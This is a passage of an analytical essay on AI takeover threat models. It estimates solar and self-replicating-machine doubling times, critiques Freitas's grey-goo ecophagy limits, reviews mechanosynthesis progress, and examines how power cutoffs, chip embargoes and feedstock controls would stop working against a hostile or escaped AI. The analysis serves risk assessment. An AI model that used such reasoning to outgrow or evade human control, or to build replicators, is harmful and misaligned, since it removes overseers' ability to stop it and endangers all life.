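- *The moisture barrier.* Water ruins perovskite, so each side of the film needs a coating of aluminium oxide. Makers of flexible electronics use a slow process to apply such coatings, and the design relies on faster ones.
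- *The battery catalyst.* The material that helps the battery take in oxygen has lasted hundreds of hours in tests, and the design needs it to last a year. With simpler catalysts, the battery would return about 50 per cent of the energy put into it instead of 55.
- *The factories.* Binder had Claude size the lightest plants that could do each job and estimate how quickly robots could build them. The longest estimate is five weeks, for the aluminium cells and the porcelain kiln.

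The film's lifetime matters less while the industry is growing. If the number of panels doubled every 16 days, those more than three months old would make up only about 2 per cent of the total, so the industry would lose little even if every panel failed at that age. The losses would become significant once the industry stopped growing.

The factory estimates worry me more, since companies take years to build a smelter. Binder repeated the calculation with as much equipment per unit of output as American industry uses now and got a doubling time of 32 days, which suggests that the result does not depend much on assuming very light factories. But that calculation leaves out construction delays, and if each factory took a year to build, power supply could not double every month.

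### When elements run short

Binder also compares the materials in his design with the world's known reserves, which are deposits that companies could now mine at a profit. He uses this to calculate the amount of power at which each reserve would run out. For comparison, humanity now uses about 18 terawatts (TW), or 18 trillion watts.

| Element | Main use in the design | Reserves run out at | Doublings from 18 TW |
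|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | Light-absorbing layers | 60 TW | 1.8 |
| Iodine | Light-absorbing layers | 70 TW | 1.9 |
| Tin | Solar cell layers | 480 TW | 4.7 |
| Nickel | Battery electrodes | 540 TW | 4.9 |
| Copper | Cables and converters | 1,100 TW | 5.9 |

Covering all the world's land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 TW. By Binder's own figures, the panels would use up known copper reserves before covering a fifth of the land, and all identified copper resources before covering a third. This contradicts his statement that copper would begin to run short only once panels covered most of the land.

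None of these shortages would necessarily stop growth. Seawater contains vast amounts of iodine, although extracting it would cost more. Engineers could probably design an absorbing layer without caesium, and aluminium can replace copper in many cables. According to Grilo, Binder does not regard scarce raw materials as a hard barrier. That seems right for the first few doublings, which would already give an AI several times humanity's present energy supply. After that, the AI would have to keep redesigning its equipment around whatever had run out and recycle nearly everything, because its panels would last only one year.

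### Using power where it is made

Without storage or long-distance transmission, the direct payback time falls from 10.4 days to 1.7. Most of the energy in the larger system goes into transmitting electricity and storing it for the night. The doubling time falls less, from 16 days to 9, because the system still has to recover the energy used to build the factories.

Heavy industry could probably manage with short cables. One of Binder's aluminium cells would need about five hectares of film, so 300 cells would need a field less than 4 km across. Robots would have to bring the ore to the field, and the smelter would have to shut down at night or run on batteries. Batteries seem more likely, because the cells do not tolerate long shutdowns well.

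Molecular machines could go further, but Binder points out that they would gain little if they still sent power across a country, because their wires would obey the same physics and their batteries would depend on the same chemical bonds. If they did all their work locally, the thickness of the solar collector would become the main limit, and he cannot rule out, on energy grounds alone, that power supply could double in several days.

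He may be cautious here. By his figures, making the two perovskite layers with present methods takes only about 0.3 MJ per square metre, which they would generate in two hours of average output. The plastic, coatings and staples account for nearly all the rest of the embodied energy. For a tiny machine that needed none of these, energy would set a much shorter minimum copying time, which is consistent with the fastest algae doubling in about two hours. Energy is therefore no reason to think that a free-living replicator, if anyone could build one, would need weeks to copy itself.

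### Machines that would eat living things

A replicator could also get its energy by consuming plants, as the machines in Drexler's "grey goo" scenario would. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) worked out how fast such machines could convert the living world into copies of themselves, a process he called global ecophagy.

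Freitas assumed that the smallest workable machine would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in 100 seconds. The descendants of one machine could then use up the biosphere in about two hours if nothing else slowed them down. He next looked at the limits that would slow them.

Self-copying machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take about a month to reach the whole planet from one place. An attacker could cut this to about three days by releasing them at a hundred places, or to 40 minutes by releasing them at a million. Scarce elements might also slow copying. The machine designs of the time contained much more sulphur than living things do, and collecting enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Freitas thought better designs could avoid much of the delay from some other scarce elements, such as nitrogen and phosphorus.

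He considered heat a more serious limit. Following Drexler, he assumed that building a kilogram of machinery would release about 100 MJ of heat. If too many machines worked at once, their heat would destroy the biomass they feed on. The water in living things boils at 100 °C, and wood can catch fire at a little over 200 °C.

Converting 10¹⁵ kg of living matter at 100 MJ per kilogram would release 10²³ joules. Over 20 months, this would average about 4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly a hundred times the heat from all human energy use. Over one week, it would average about 320 watts per square metre, more than the roughly 240 watts of sunlight that the Earth absorbs on average.

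Freitas's own total was five times as large, because he estimated the mass of living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg. His machines would therefore release almost 20 watts per square metre over 20 months. This would raise the average temperature by 4 °C, according to his formula, which balances incoming heat against what the warmed surface radiates into space. He thought climatologists would immediately detect any greater warming, so the machines would need at least about 20 months to finish without being detected by their heat.

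### How much living matter there is

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies and estimated that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, give or take a factor of 1.7. Dry living matter weighs about twice as much as its carbon, so the total dry mass is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg, or about a fifth of Freitas's figure. He assumed twice as much carbon and included water, which cannot serve as fuel. With the lower total, and still at 100 MJ per kilogram, his machines could consume the biomass in about four months while keeping warming within 4 °C.

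The machines would probably run out of fuel before even four months had passed. Dry wood releases about 19 MJ per kilogram when it burns. If all living matter released that much per kilogram, the total would be about 2 × 10²² joules, a fifth of what the conversion would need. The machines could build about 2 × 10¹⁴ kg of copies before the fuel ran out. Freitas recognised that chemical energy alone might not be enough to finish the conversion, but his heat calculation did not account for this.

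The machines could not release more heat than their food contained, and at the rate that causes 4 °C of warming, they would release all of it in about 25 days. They would end up with fewer copies of themselves, but all life would still be gone.

### Finney's objections

Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, called the paper's 20-month case absurd because it assumed that the machines could consume the biosphere without anyone noticing. People would see the destruction even if they did not detect the heat. If the machines did not try to hide, they could run hotter and finish sooner.

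The original paper supports him. Its table shows that the last doubling could take about twelve days if the machines let the Earth warm to the boiling point of water. In the paper's seven-month case, the average temperature rises to 27 °C. But the paper counts the energy of the whole biosphere once in its 20-month estimate and twice in its seven-month estimate. If both were calculated like the 20-month estimate, the seven-month case should take less than four months.

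Finney also thought 100 MJ per kilogram was too wasteful, particularly for machines designed to avoid detection. At 10 MJ, he calculated, the seven months would fall to about three weeks. Removing the double counting would cut that to eleven days. He noted that Freitas put the figure for plants at 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon, so Freitas seemed to assume that advanced machines would be less efficient than grass. But a kilogram of carbon in sugar stores about 39 MJ, so the plant figure seems to measure the energy plants store, not the heat they give off, which weakens the comparison.

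He went too far when he suggested that the most efficient design might finish in 76 seconds. That figure comes from a part of the paper that ignores heat and assumes a machine can copy itself in one second, which Freitas considered probably unachievable. Even at the lowest energy use Drexler thought possible, 0.1 MJ per kilogram, the paper's heat table gives about 1,000 seconds for the last doubling alone.

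Bradbury (2000), in *Re*, defended the paper the next day. He agreed that the 20-month case made little sense as a story, but said its purpose was to define limits. He also doubted that a machine could be both fast and efficient. A process that wastes very little energy has to run almost reversibly, and therefore slowly, and he knew of no evidence that this could be avoided. This tradeoff is a good reason to doubt the most extreme estimates, but Finney's 10 MJ is still a hundred times Drexler's minimum.

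Finney's last objection was that detecting the machines would not stop them. The paper describes defensive machines that could inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth once a year, but attackers that are cruder than plants. Finney thought that anyone able to build such a defence could have built a much better attacker long before. Bradbury replied that the two sides would probably have similar technology, and that destroying a complicated machine takes much less energy than building one. That is true, but the defenders would have to be ready before the attack began.

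### Machines that live on sunlight

Solar-powered machines would mostly avoid the heat limit. Nearly all the sunlight they used would have warmed the Earth anyway, so they would add heat only by absorbing light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. The amount of sunlight they could catch would limit them instead. Once they covered the available surface, new machines would only shade old ones, and growth would stop being exponential.

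Freitas applied this to machines that live on bare rock and contain mostly silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen. If they covered all the land and used sunlight with 30 per cent efficiency, they would have about 6,000 TW, the same as Binder's panels. At 100 MJ per kilogram, they could build 60 million kg of machinery a second. They would take 2.6 years to build a mass equal to Freitas's figure for the biosphere, or about seven months using the newer figure.

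Growth on a surface can slow long before the surface is full. Freitas and Merkle describe six-sided factories packed side by side, each of which builds its copies next to itself. Their number can grow exponentially for only five generations, because after that the factories in the middle have no free sides and only those at the edge can add copies. Wind or vehicles could postpone this by carrying new copies to empty ground.

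Freitas's fastest solar case is a machine that floats in the air. It would take its carbon from carbon dioxide and would have to consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, because air contains almost nothing else it could use. Freitas thought this would be very difficult but possible in theory. He calculated that a machine about half a thousandth of a millimetre across could copy itself in 46 minutes. Starting from one machine, the population would block 1 per cent of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after two days, leaving about three and a half hours between first detection and darkness.

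After that, the machines would shade one another, and their total output would stay constant. They would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. The two days also exclude the time the machines would need to spread around the world, so an attacker would have to release them in hundreds of places or wait about a month for the wind to carry them.

### The correction in the footnote

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses this airborne case to argue that an AI with such technology could quickly eliminate its rivals. The supplement adds that the machines would consume the entire biosphere while they darkened the sky. Freitas's airborne machines would feed on carbon dioxide instead of the biosphere, although most plants would eventually die in the dark.

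According to a footnote, Freitas treated his results as the fastest possible, but he had wrongly followed Drexler in assuming that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. He therefore expected radiation shielding to make up most of each machine's mass. The footnote gives a possible range of three hours to thirty days for the real minimum time to consume the biosphere, starting from one replicator.

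The footnote is right about the airborne machines. Their graphite shields against ultraviolet light take up about 99 per cent of their volume. Freitas also considered sturdier machines that could survive up to a hundred broken bonds, but these would still need a substantial shield. His formulas imply that machines needing no shield could copy themselves in about ten minutes and would bring darkness after about 11 hours instead of two days.

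The 72 days would not change, however, because by then the machines would already be catching all the sunlight, and making them smaller would not provide more. They could finish sooner only by converting the light more efficiently or using less energy for each copy. The correction also does not shorten the time calculated for machines that eat living things, because that calculation does not involve shielding.

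Three hours also looks far too short. A replicator would have to travel at more than five times the speed of sound to reach the other side of the world, 20,000 km away, in that time. If the machines burned all living matter in three hours, they would release an average of about 13,000 watts per square metre of land, more than ten times the strength of full sunlight. Most plants would catch fire before the machines could use them. Thirty days is much easier to defend because it is long enough for the wind to carry the machines around the world and for the heat to escape with only about 3 °C of warming.

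## How long it would take to invent such machines

Physics seems to allow a machine that lives on sunlight, air and soil, but nobody knows how to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could work it out quickly. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that engineering tasks like this seem "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and that testing probably need not take very long. They also expect a superintelligence on existing hardware to think at least 10,000 times as fast as people. At that speed, a month of human thought takes about four minutes. Invention could then take only days if it is nearly all thinking, but a faster mind would save much less time if most of the process is waiting for experiments.

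### The case for a short testing phase

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a very fast mind would spend much of its time waiting. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement, compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip in which riding a horse to the shop and back takes two hours. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 72 minutes rather than 18, because the hour inside the shop stays the same.

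They answer that an intelligent AI could also shorten the time spent on physical experiments. It might find that old data already contain the result it wants. It could run many crude tests at once instead of one careful test, or combine several questions in a single experiment and do the extra work of separating the results. It could also build a device that would work whichever of its ten best guesses was right. It could speed up laboratory work too, for example by designing one bacterium that makes every drug it wants to try, so that technicians have only one thing to produce.

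The page gives several examples from human research. Programmers can test a program in seconds, so they write something that roughly works and then fix it. The designers of a space probe cannot do that, so they work out nearly everything before launch, though they also spend years shaking, heating and freezing the hardware on the ground. The Human Genome Project is a better example. Scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after methods had improved, but the project still took thirteen of its planned fifteen years.

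The supplement also argues that careful physicists could tell that Einstein's theory of gravity was right before astronomers tested it during the eclipse of 1919, because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The history supports this even better than the supplement suggests, since Einstein had predicted only half the correct bending of starlight in 1911 and corrected the figure in 1915 without any eclipse measurements. But his theory consists of a few equations about a system with very few complicating factors, while a replicator would have thousands of parts, any of which might fail for a reason nobody had thought to include in the equations.

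Protein folding may be the strongest example for their side, though they do not use it here. Laboratories often needed months or years to find the shape of a single protein. Since 2020, AlphaFold, an AI from Google DeepMind, has predicted most shapes well enough to be useful, usually within minutes or hours. It learned from about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over half a century. Hardly any such data exist for machines that place atoms one by one.

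### What titotal found in 2023

*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), written by a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, reviews progress in mechanosynthesis, the method of pressing molecules into place. The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and Merkle, had published a schedule for demonstrating the basic reaction on diamond, then building complex structures with it, then running many tools in parallel, all by 2023. It expected commercial nanofactories by 2030. By 2023 the group had not placed a single pair of carbon atoms on diamond, and every publication on its list appeared to be theoretical.

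One of those papers simulated a tool that carries two carbon atoms on a tip of germanium. The tool presses the pair onto a diamond surface, where the atoms form bonds, and then pulls away. In the first simulations, the carbon came away with the tool four times out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, the carbon stayed on the surface every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The calculations also showed that two tools would fuse if their tips met, and that one tool could tear hydrogen atoms off another.

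Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team that joined the project. The team gave up on diamond after ten months, with only a few blurred images. Its microscope scans a surface with a tip that must end in the right arrangement of atoms, and the tip is easily spoiled. On silicon, researchers can repair the tip with a pulse of voltage or by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. This problem made the theorists' years of calculations on the best tool for diamond useless for the time being. The team switched to silicon and had more success.

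titotal guessed from this history that nanofactories, if they were possible at all, were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research. Enthusiasts had been far too optimistic before. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

The 60-year estimate is for human researchers, so it does not directly answer Yudkowsky and Soares. But titotal also gave reasons to think that AI would not shrink the figure to almost nothing. Nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly except for very small systems, and the standard approximation needs roughly eight times as much computing when the number of atoms doubles. A good simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and an AI that thinks faster would not speed it up unless it also found a better method. An AI can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, but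 laboratory experiments are far slower because someone has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last experiment went wrong.

### Mechanosynthesis in 2026

The field was more active in 2023 than it looked. CBN Nano Technologies had been working on the problem for years, and it has since done some of what Moriarty's team could not. The company began as Nanofactory Corporation, according to a biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* of a scientist who joined it in 2008. The Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies. Freitas and Merkle have co-written papers from the company.

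An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. CBN's researchers instead scatter upright molecules over one surface and move a flat silicon chip above them, so each molecule serves as a tip and also carries the material to be delivered. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) describes how they used such a molecule to pull a single hydrogen atom off a chosen spot.

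The next step was to add atoms. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen positions, working at 4 degrees above absolute zero. First they knocked two hydrogen atoms off the chip to make a reactive spot, and stripped a protective iodine atom from a molecule carrying a carbon pair. Then they lined up the molecule with the spot and brought them together repeatedly, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time and taking an image after every attempt, until the image changed. Each molecule delivers one pair, so they had to find a new molecule for the next.

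This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The team arranged 18 carbon atoms in an X, and joined two pairs to make a chain of four. The largest structure with reported success rates has eight atoms and takes four deliveries. Each delivery succeeded between 84 and 97 per cent of the time, so the chance of getting all four right is about 70 per cent. At 93 per cent a step, a structure that took a hundred steps would come out perfect less than once in a thousand tries, while Drexler's imagined factory arm would make only one mistake in a trillion steps.

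A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), describes a round of design and testing in this field. The researchers first used the same kind of molecule on bare silicon, without preparing the spot. It delivered its carbon only 54 per cent of the time and often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead, so they could rarely aim for a structure that needed more than about five steps. They then designed a molecule for removing silicon by replacing the one germanium atom with carbon, which they expected to hold on more tightly, and shortening the legs. The new molecule removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials.

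Both sides could cite this result. The researchers designed a better tool by reasoning from the strengths of chemical bonds, and it worked at once. But the same kind of reasoning had been a poor guide to the original tool. For the carbon to stay on the chip, its bond to germanium has to break before its bond to silicon. Simple calculations gave the two bonds almost equal strength, with the germanium bond very slightly stronger, yet in Cowie and colleagues' experiments on prepared spots it nearly always broke first. A fuller simulation matches that result, but without the experiments the team could hardly have known how far to trust the simulation.

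Moriarty had told titotal that routinely picking up an atom and dropping it elsewhere was much harder than pushing atoms across a surface. CBN has largely solved a version of this problem on silicon. It has not built a gear or any other moving part, and has not worked on diamond in these experiments. About eighteen years after its scientists started, the company has reached something like the first step on the Nanofactory Collaboration's list and has begun the second.

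### Synthetic cells and robot laboratories

The biological route starts much further ahead, because living cells already copy themselves and an AI could alter them instead of starting from nothing. Progress in building cells from scratch is still a useful measure of how well people understand them. In July 2026, Kate Adamala and Aaron Engelhart's teams at the University of Minnesota packed nonliving components into a membrane and watched the result, nicknamed SpudCell, grow, copy its DNA and divide (*For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was not involved, said in *This synthetic cell is a 'meaningful' step towards building life from scratch* (Henderson, 2026) that it allows a real engineering approach to biology that was not feasible before.

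SpudCell is a long way from closure. It cannot make ribosomes, so researchers have to supply them from the bacterium *E. coli*, along with nutrients and the fatty molecules for its membrane. Youmshajekian (2026), in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, reports that the cells falter after five rounds of division, when only about 30 per cent of them have the whole genome. If the same share is lost in each round, roughly 79 per cent of daughter cells inherit the whole genome at each division. That loss alone would not stop the population from growing, because each cell with a whole genome would still produce about 1.6 daughters with one. The reliance on supplied ribosomes seems to be the bigger problem, but the team does not know exactly why the cells falter. The bioengineer Michael Jewett, who did not take part, thinks a fully self-replicating synthetic cell is still pretty far away.

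Automated laboratories can already run some kinds of experiment much faster than people can. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described a project in which GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside cells. Ginkgo's robots tested the mixtures in six rounds, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40 per cent. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that can move individual molecules, which is closer to the work at CBN.

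Automated labs can also produce wrong results quickly. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Outside chemists reviewed the data and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials, partly because its software had analyzed the X-ray measurements incorrectly. The robots mixed and heated the powders without much trouble, but checking what they had made was harder.

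### Counting the tests

A simple model makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that invention proceeds in cycles. In each cycle the inventor thinks of a design, tests it, and uses the result to choose the next one. Then

total time = number of cycles × (thinking time + testing time)

Experiments that run side by side belong to the same cycle, so GPT-5's 36,000 mixtures took only six. The numbers below are invented.

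| Cycles | Thinking per cycle | Testing per cycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 days | 7 days | 20 years |
| 200 | none | 7 days | 3.8 years |
| 50 | none | 7 days | 1 year |
| 50 | none | 60 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | none | 7 days | 19 years |

With 200 cycles, even an AI that thinks instantly would be only about five times as fast as human inventors. To finish in a year, it would also have to need fewer tests, for example by choosing designs so well that 50 cycles are enough. But if the problem needs 1,000 cycles, an AI that thinks instantly would take nearly as long as the people in the first row. So the dispute is mainly over how many tests the machines would need and how long each would take, rather than how fast the AI thinks.

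In the comments on titotal's investigation, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, pressed titotal on whether a million superintelligences could invent such machines within a few years, rather than on how long people would take. They partly agreed about what is possible. Kokotajlo put the chance that some self-copying machine, in any material, could be dramatically more impressive than ordinary life at 95 per cent. titotal was at least as confident that something could outdo bacteria, but had no idea by how much. For machines made of diamond, Kokotajlo put the chance at perhaps 80 per cent and titotal at no more than 10.

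They disagreed more about laboratories. titotal expected experiments to be the bottleneck. An AI that relied on human technicians would have to work at human speed, and replacing them would require an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo answered that superintelligences with an obedient nation to help them might build one in less than a year, or a couple of years at most. Until then they could direct human technicians, and he did not accept that this would limit them to human speed. He gave roughly even odds that they would get some kind of very powerful nanofactory, but admitted that he had made the number up and said he thought titotal was doing the same.

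The length of a test would depend a lot on the machine. Very small things work quickly, and one dish can hold millions of them. If an AI already had a machine that copied itself every hour, it could watch a thousand generations in six weeks. But it would have to build that machine first, and some of the early cycles must happen in order, because each new tool has to be made with earlier ones. Early cycles can also be very long. Moriarty's team spent ten months learning that it could not get a clear picture of diamond. Ten setbacks of that length, one after another, would take more than eight years.

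An AI could avoid many such setbacks by knowing more practical chemistry than any theorist and by trying several materials at once. Even so, dry machines that place atoms seem more likely to take a few years to invent than a few weeks, and they could easily take decades if many cycles are needed. Altered living cells would probably take less time, since biologists can already order DNA and grow a new strain within days or weeks.

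### Where checking is cheap

AI has advanced fastest in subjects where testing takes almost no time or money. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof solved the hardest one, which only five human contestants solved. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step almost at once. An AI working in Lean can therefore go through an enormous number of cycles of trial and error.

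AI has become much better at mathematics since then, which is good evidence for the part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about thinking. It is much weaker evidence about chemistry, where the nearest thing to Lean is a simulation, which can be wrong. But an AI this good at mathematics might invent much better ways to simulate molecules. Calculations would then replace some of the tests in the table, and the total could fall a long way.

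In 2023 titotal was using AI mainly to write code faster and to help with bureaucratic applications, neither of which shortens experiments. Moriarty had suggested in a book that machine learning could take over slow laboratory jobs, such as getting a microscope's tip into good condition and positioning single atoms. That would shorten the tests, though titotal expected other steps, such as preparing samples, to stay slow.

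### Epoch AI's proposal

People who predict how long such inventions would take usually show very little of their reasoning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, complained in July 2026 that people had thought hard about how capable AI might become but had barely considered how difficult particular inventions would be. It quoted Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technologies such as molecular nanotechnology within a year or two.

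Epoch AI proposed a way to check such claims. A researcher would define one technology precisely, state assumptions about the AI, and estimate how long that AI would take to develop the technology or what resources it would need. The assumptions might include the number of AI workers, their speed and the physical equipment they control, but they need not describe a superintelligence. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If the expert-level AIs could not, people would at least know which further abilities they were arguing about.

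Epoch AI cites two successes to show that this sort of analysis can work. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could drive a rocket fast enough for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay signals around nearly the whole world, about 19 years before satellites did this. Epoch AI admits that it picked these cases to support its point, and that a list of all the failed attempts might look much worse.

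Another weakness of the examples is that no one could have used the theory to predict how long the invention would take. Tsiolkovsky's equation showed that a space rocket could work, but not that it would take 41 years. Drexler's *Nanosystems*, published in 1992, is the same kind of analysis, and CBN's researchers reported placing their first carbon pairs 34 years later. To estimate an invention time for a free-living replicator, someone would have to list the unsolved steps and judge how many rounds of testing each would need. Epoch AI could think of only one public example of the work it wants, Damon Binder's study of solar power. Binder calculated how fast an industry could copy his design once it had working parts, but did not estimate how long the parts would take to perfect.

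## What independence would change in physical-world risk

An AI that no longer needed human workers would still have weak points. For example, if its robots ran ordinary chip plants, an enemy could block the ports that supplied them. A blockade would not affect a machine that got its energy from sunlight and its materials from soil. The table compares the four degrees of independence.

| | Free from human expertise | Free from human labour | Free from distant suppliers | Free from prepared materials and factories |
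|---|---|---|---|---|
| How visible is the build-up? | It looks like ordinary business | Mines, power stations and robots are in plain view | One site, perhaps small enough to disguise | Perhaps invisible until the last doublings |
| Who could refuse to cooperate? | Probably tens of millions of workers | Plant owners, officials, other AI systems | Whoever controls the land | Nobody |
| What could people cut off? | Labour, chips, power, materials | Chips, power, materials, shipping | Nothing, but they could attack the site | Almost nothing |
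| Could defenders keep pace? | Yes, with similar AI advice | Yes, if they automate at about the same time | Yes, if they find the site early | Only with defences they have already built |
| What limits the final scale? | The number of workers | Energy, minerals and land | Local resources, until the AI builds more sites | Sunlight, food, heat and scarce elements |

### How the weak points shift

An AI with all the expertise but no robots would be hard to spot, because its workers would be doing normal jobs in normal factories, and satellite images would not show that an AI was instructing them through earpieces. Economists might notice the rise in output. *The industrial explosion* predicts that AI direction would increase output tenfold, assuming that each worker becomes twice as productive, organisations become three times as effective and twice as many people do manual work. But such a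 rise would look like an economic boom, and it would level off once the AI had run out of people to direct.

Robots would remove that limit, but the construction would be easy to see. Matching humanity's present energy use with the thin solar film described in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* would take about 450,000 km² of it, roughly the area of Sweden. People who saw the build-up might still not recognise it as a threat. In *AI 2027*, the special economic zones are public projects that both governments want, and nobody can tell from the air that the AI planning them is hostile.

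A single self-contained site might be easier to disguise. NASA's proposed lunar factory would have drawn about as much power as 1,400 American homes, so a site that size would not stand out on an industrial estate. But that design could not make its own microelectronics, and a site that could might have to be far larger.

Giving up distant suppliers might make an AI easier to destroy at first. An attack on its only self-sufficient site could destroy it, whereas a worldwide robot industry would only be slowed by the loss of one port. If each site copied itself once a year, the AI would have eight sites after three years, and its independence would then make it harder to destroy.

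The limits on final scale leave room for a lot of growth at every degree of independence except freedom from human expertise. Waste heat would eventually constrain an industry that ran on nuclear power. At about 1,200 terawatts, six doublings from today's energy use, its waste heat would equal 1 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which is probably enough to warm the planet by a degree or two. An AI could therefore become far more powerful than humanity before heat held it back.

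### How much warning people would get

Growth by a factor of 1,000 takes about ten doublings. A robot-run economy that used present methods and doubled every year would need ten years to grow that much. If industry came close to the energy limits Binder calculated and doubled every two weeks, it would need 20 weeks. A replicator that doubled every day would need ten days.

A replicator could also start much smaller than an economy. Growing from a microgram to 10¹² kg, the mass that the engineered insects in an earlier example reached after 100 days, takes about 70 doublings. At one doubling a day, the population would weigh a kilogram after 30 days and 1,000 tonnes after 50. Spread evenly over the world's land, it would amount to about 7 grams per square kilometre on day 50, 7 kg on day 60 and about 7 tonnes on day 70.

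Each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined, so the last ten doublings produce 99.9 per cent of the final mass. Nearly all the damage and most of the warning signs would come at the end.

Fast doubling also limits how much better instruments can help. A detector a thousand times as sensitive would find the population about ten doublings sooner. That would give ten more years of warning against a robot economy that doubles yearly, but only ten more days against a replicator that doubles daily. Killing 99.9 per cent of the machines would also set them back about ten doublings, so the daily replicator would recover in about ten days if defenders stopped there.

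These times leave out invention, which could take much longer than the growth. Suppose an AI spends five years inventing a machine that doubles every day. Growing from a microgram to 10¹² kg adds only ten weeks, or more if the machines have to wait for the wind to spread them. Over the same period, a robot industry that doubled every year would grow about 37-fold. People could watch the robot industry expand throughout, but the replicator would be only laboratory work until the last few weeks, so the best chance to stop it is before the first one works.

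### Safeguards that rely on dependence

Cutting off the electricity would be the quickest way to stop a hostile AI whose location people knew. Backup generators at a data centre usually have fuel for a few days at most. A centre with its own power station is harder to stop, but if it burns gas, somebody can close the pipeline. Solar panels and batteries on the site would need no outside fuel. Cutting off the power would therefore stop working permanently once an AI no longer needed distant suppliers, and a large stock of panels could make it ineffective for decades before that.

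Stopping chip deliveries works more slowly. It prevents an AI from growing, but the AI can keep running on the chips it already has, which may last for years. The United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the Dutch government does not allow ASML to sell its EUV lithography machines there. These rules are meant to hold back a rival country, but governments could use the same methods to ration chips to an AI they distrusted.

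The rules depend on politics, and smugglers evade them. In April 2025 the US government blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, and in July it said it would allow them again. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

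Lithography is a stronger control point because only ASML makes the most advanced machines. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a hypothetical in which the United States would have to rediscover everything ASML has learned before it could make more chips. An AI with complete expertise would shorten that work, so this safeguard starts to weaken at the first degree of independence. The AI would still need the machines themselves and thousands of specialized parts. Robots could assemble the machines, but an embargo on the parts would work until the AI could make all of them itself, which is the third degree.

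Strikes would fail first, once robots could do the strikers' jobs. Controls on feedstock would last longest. A government could license the purified gases that a nanofactory uses, much as governments license explosives. The licences would no longer constrain an AI once its machines could run on untreated air and soil, or once it could make its own feedstock on site from air and water.

Governments can also control the AI models themselves. Binder mentions that in 2026 the US government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, much faster than any chip control could take effect. But such controls restrict who may use a model, and would not affect a copy that had escaped to hardware outside the company's control.

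An embargo that lasts for years can also end the dependence it relies on. Export controls gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, and an AI that expected people to ration its chips would have the same reason to find another source. Supply controls are probably more reliable as a way to gain time than as a permanent arrangement.

### When a small lead would be decisive

Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the first AI with machines that live on air and sunlight might need only a few months' lead to destroy every competitor, human or AI.

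Whether a few months is a long time depends on the doubling time. If two sides start with equal industries and one starts growing three months before the other, it will be ahead by a factor of

2^(lead / doubling time)

At one doubling a year, a three-month lead gives the leader 19 per cent more of everything, which would help in a war but would hardly settle it. At one doubling every two weeks, the leader has about 90 times as much. At one doubling a day, a microgram could grow past 10¹² kg with three weeks to spare. The claim is therefore reasonable for the machines in the supplement, but not for robot factories.

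Even with fast machines, the leader needs a working replicator when its lead begins, rather than a design that still needs testing. Its rivals must be unable to steal the design or destroy the first few machines. The leader must also be able to turn its growing mass of machines into a weapon without harming itself, which is easier for an AI that does not need the biosphere than for a country that does.

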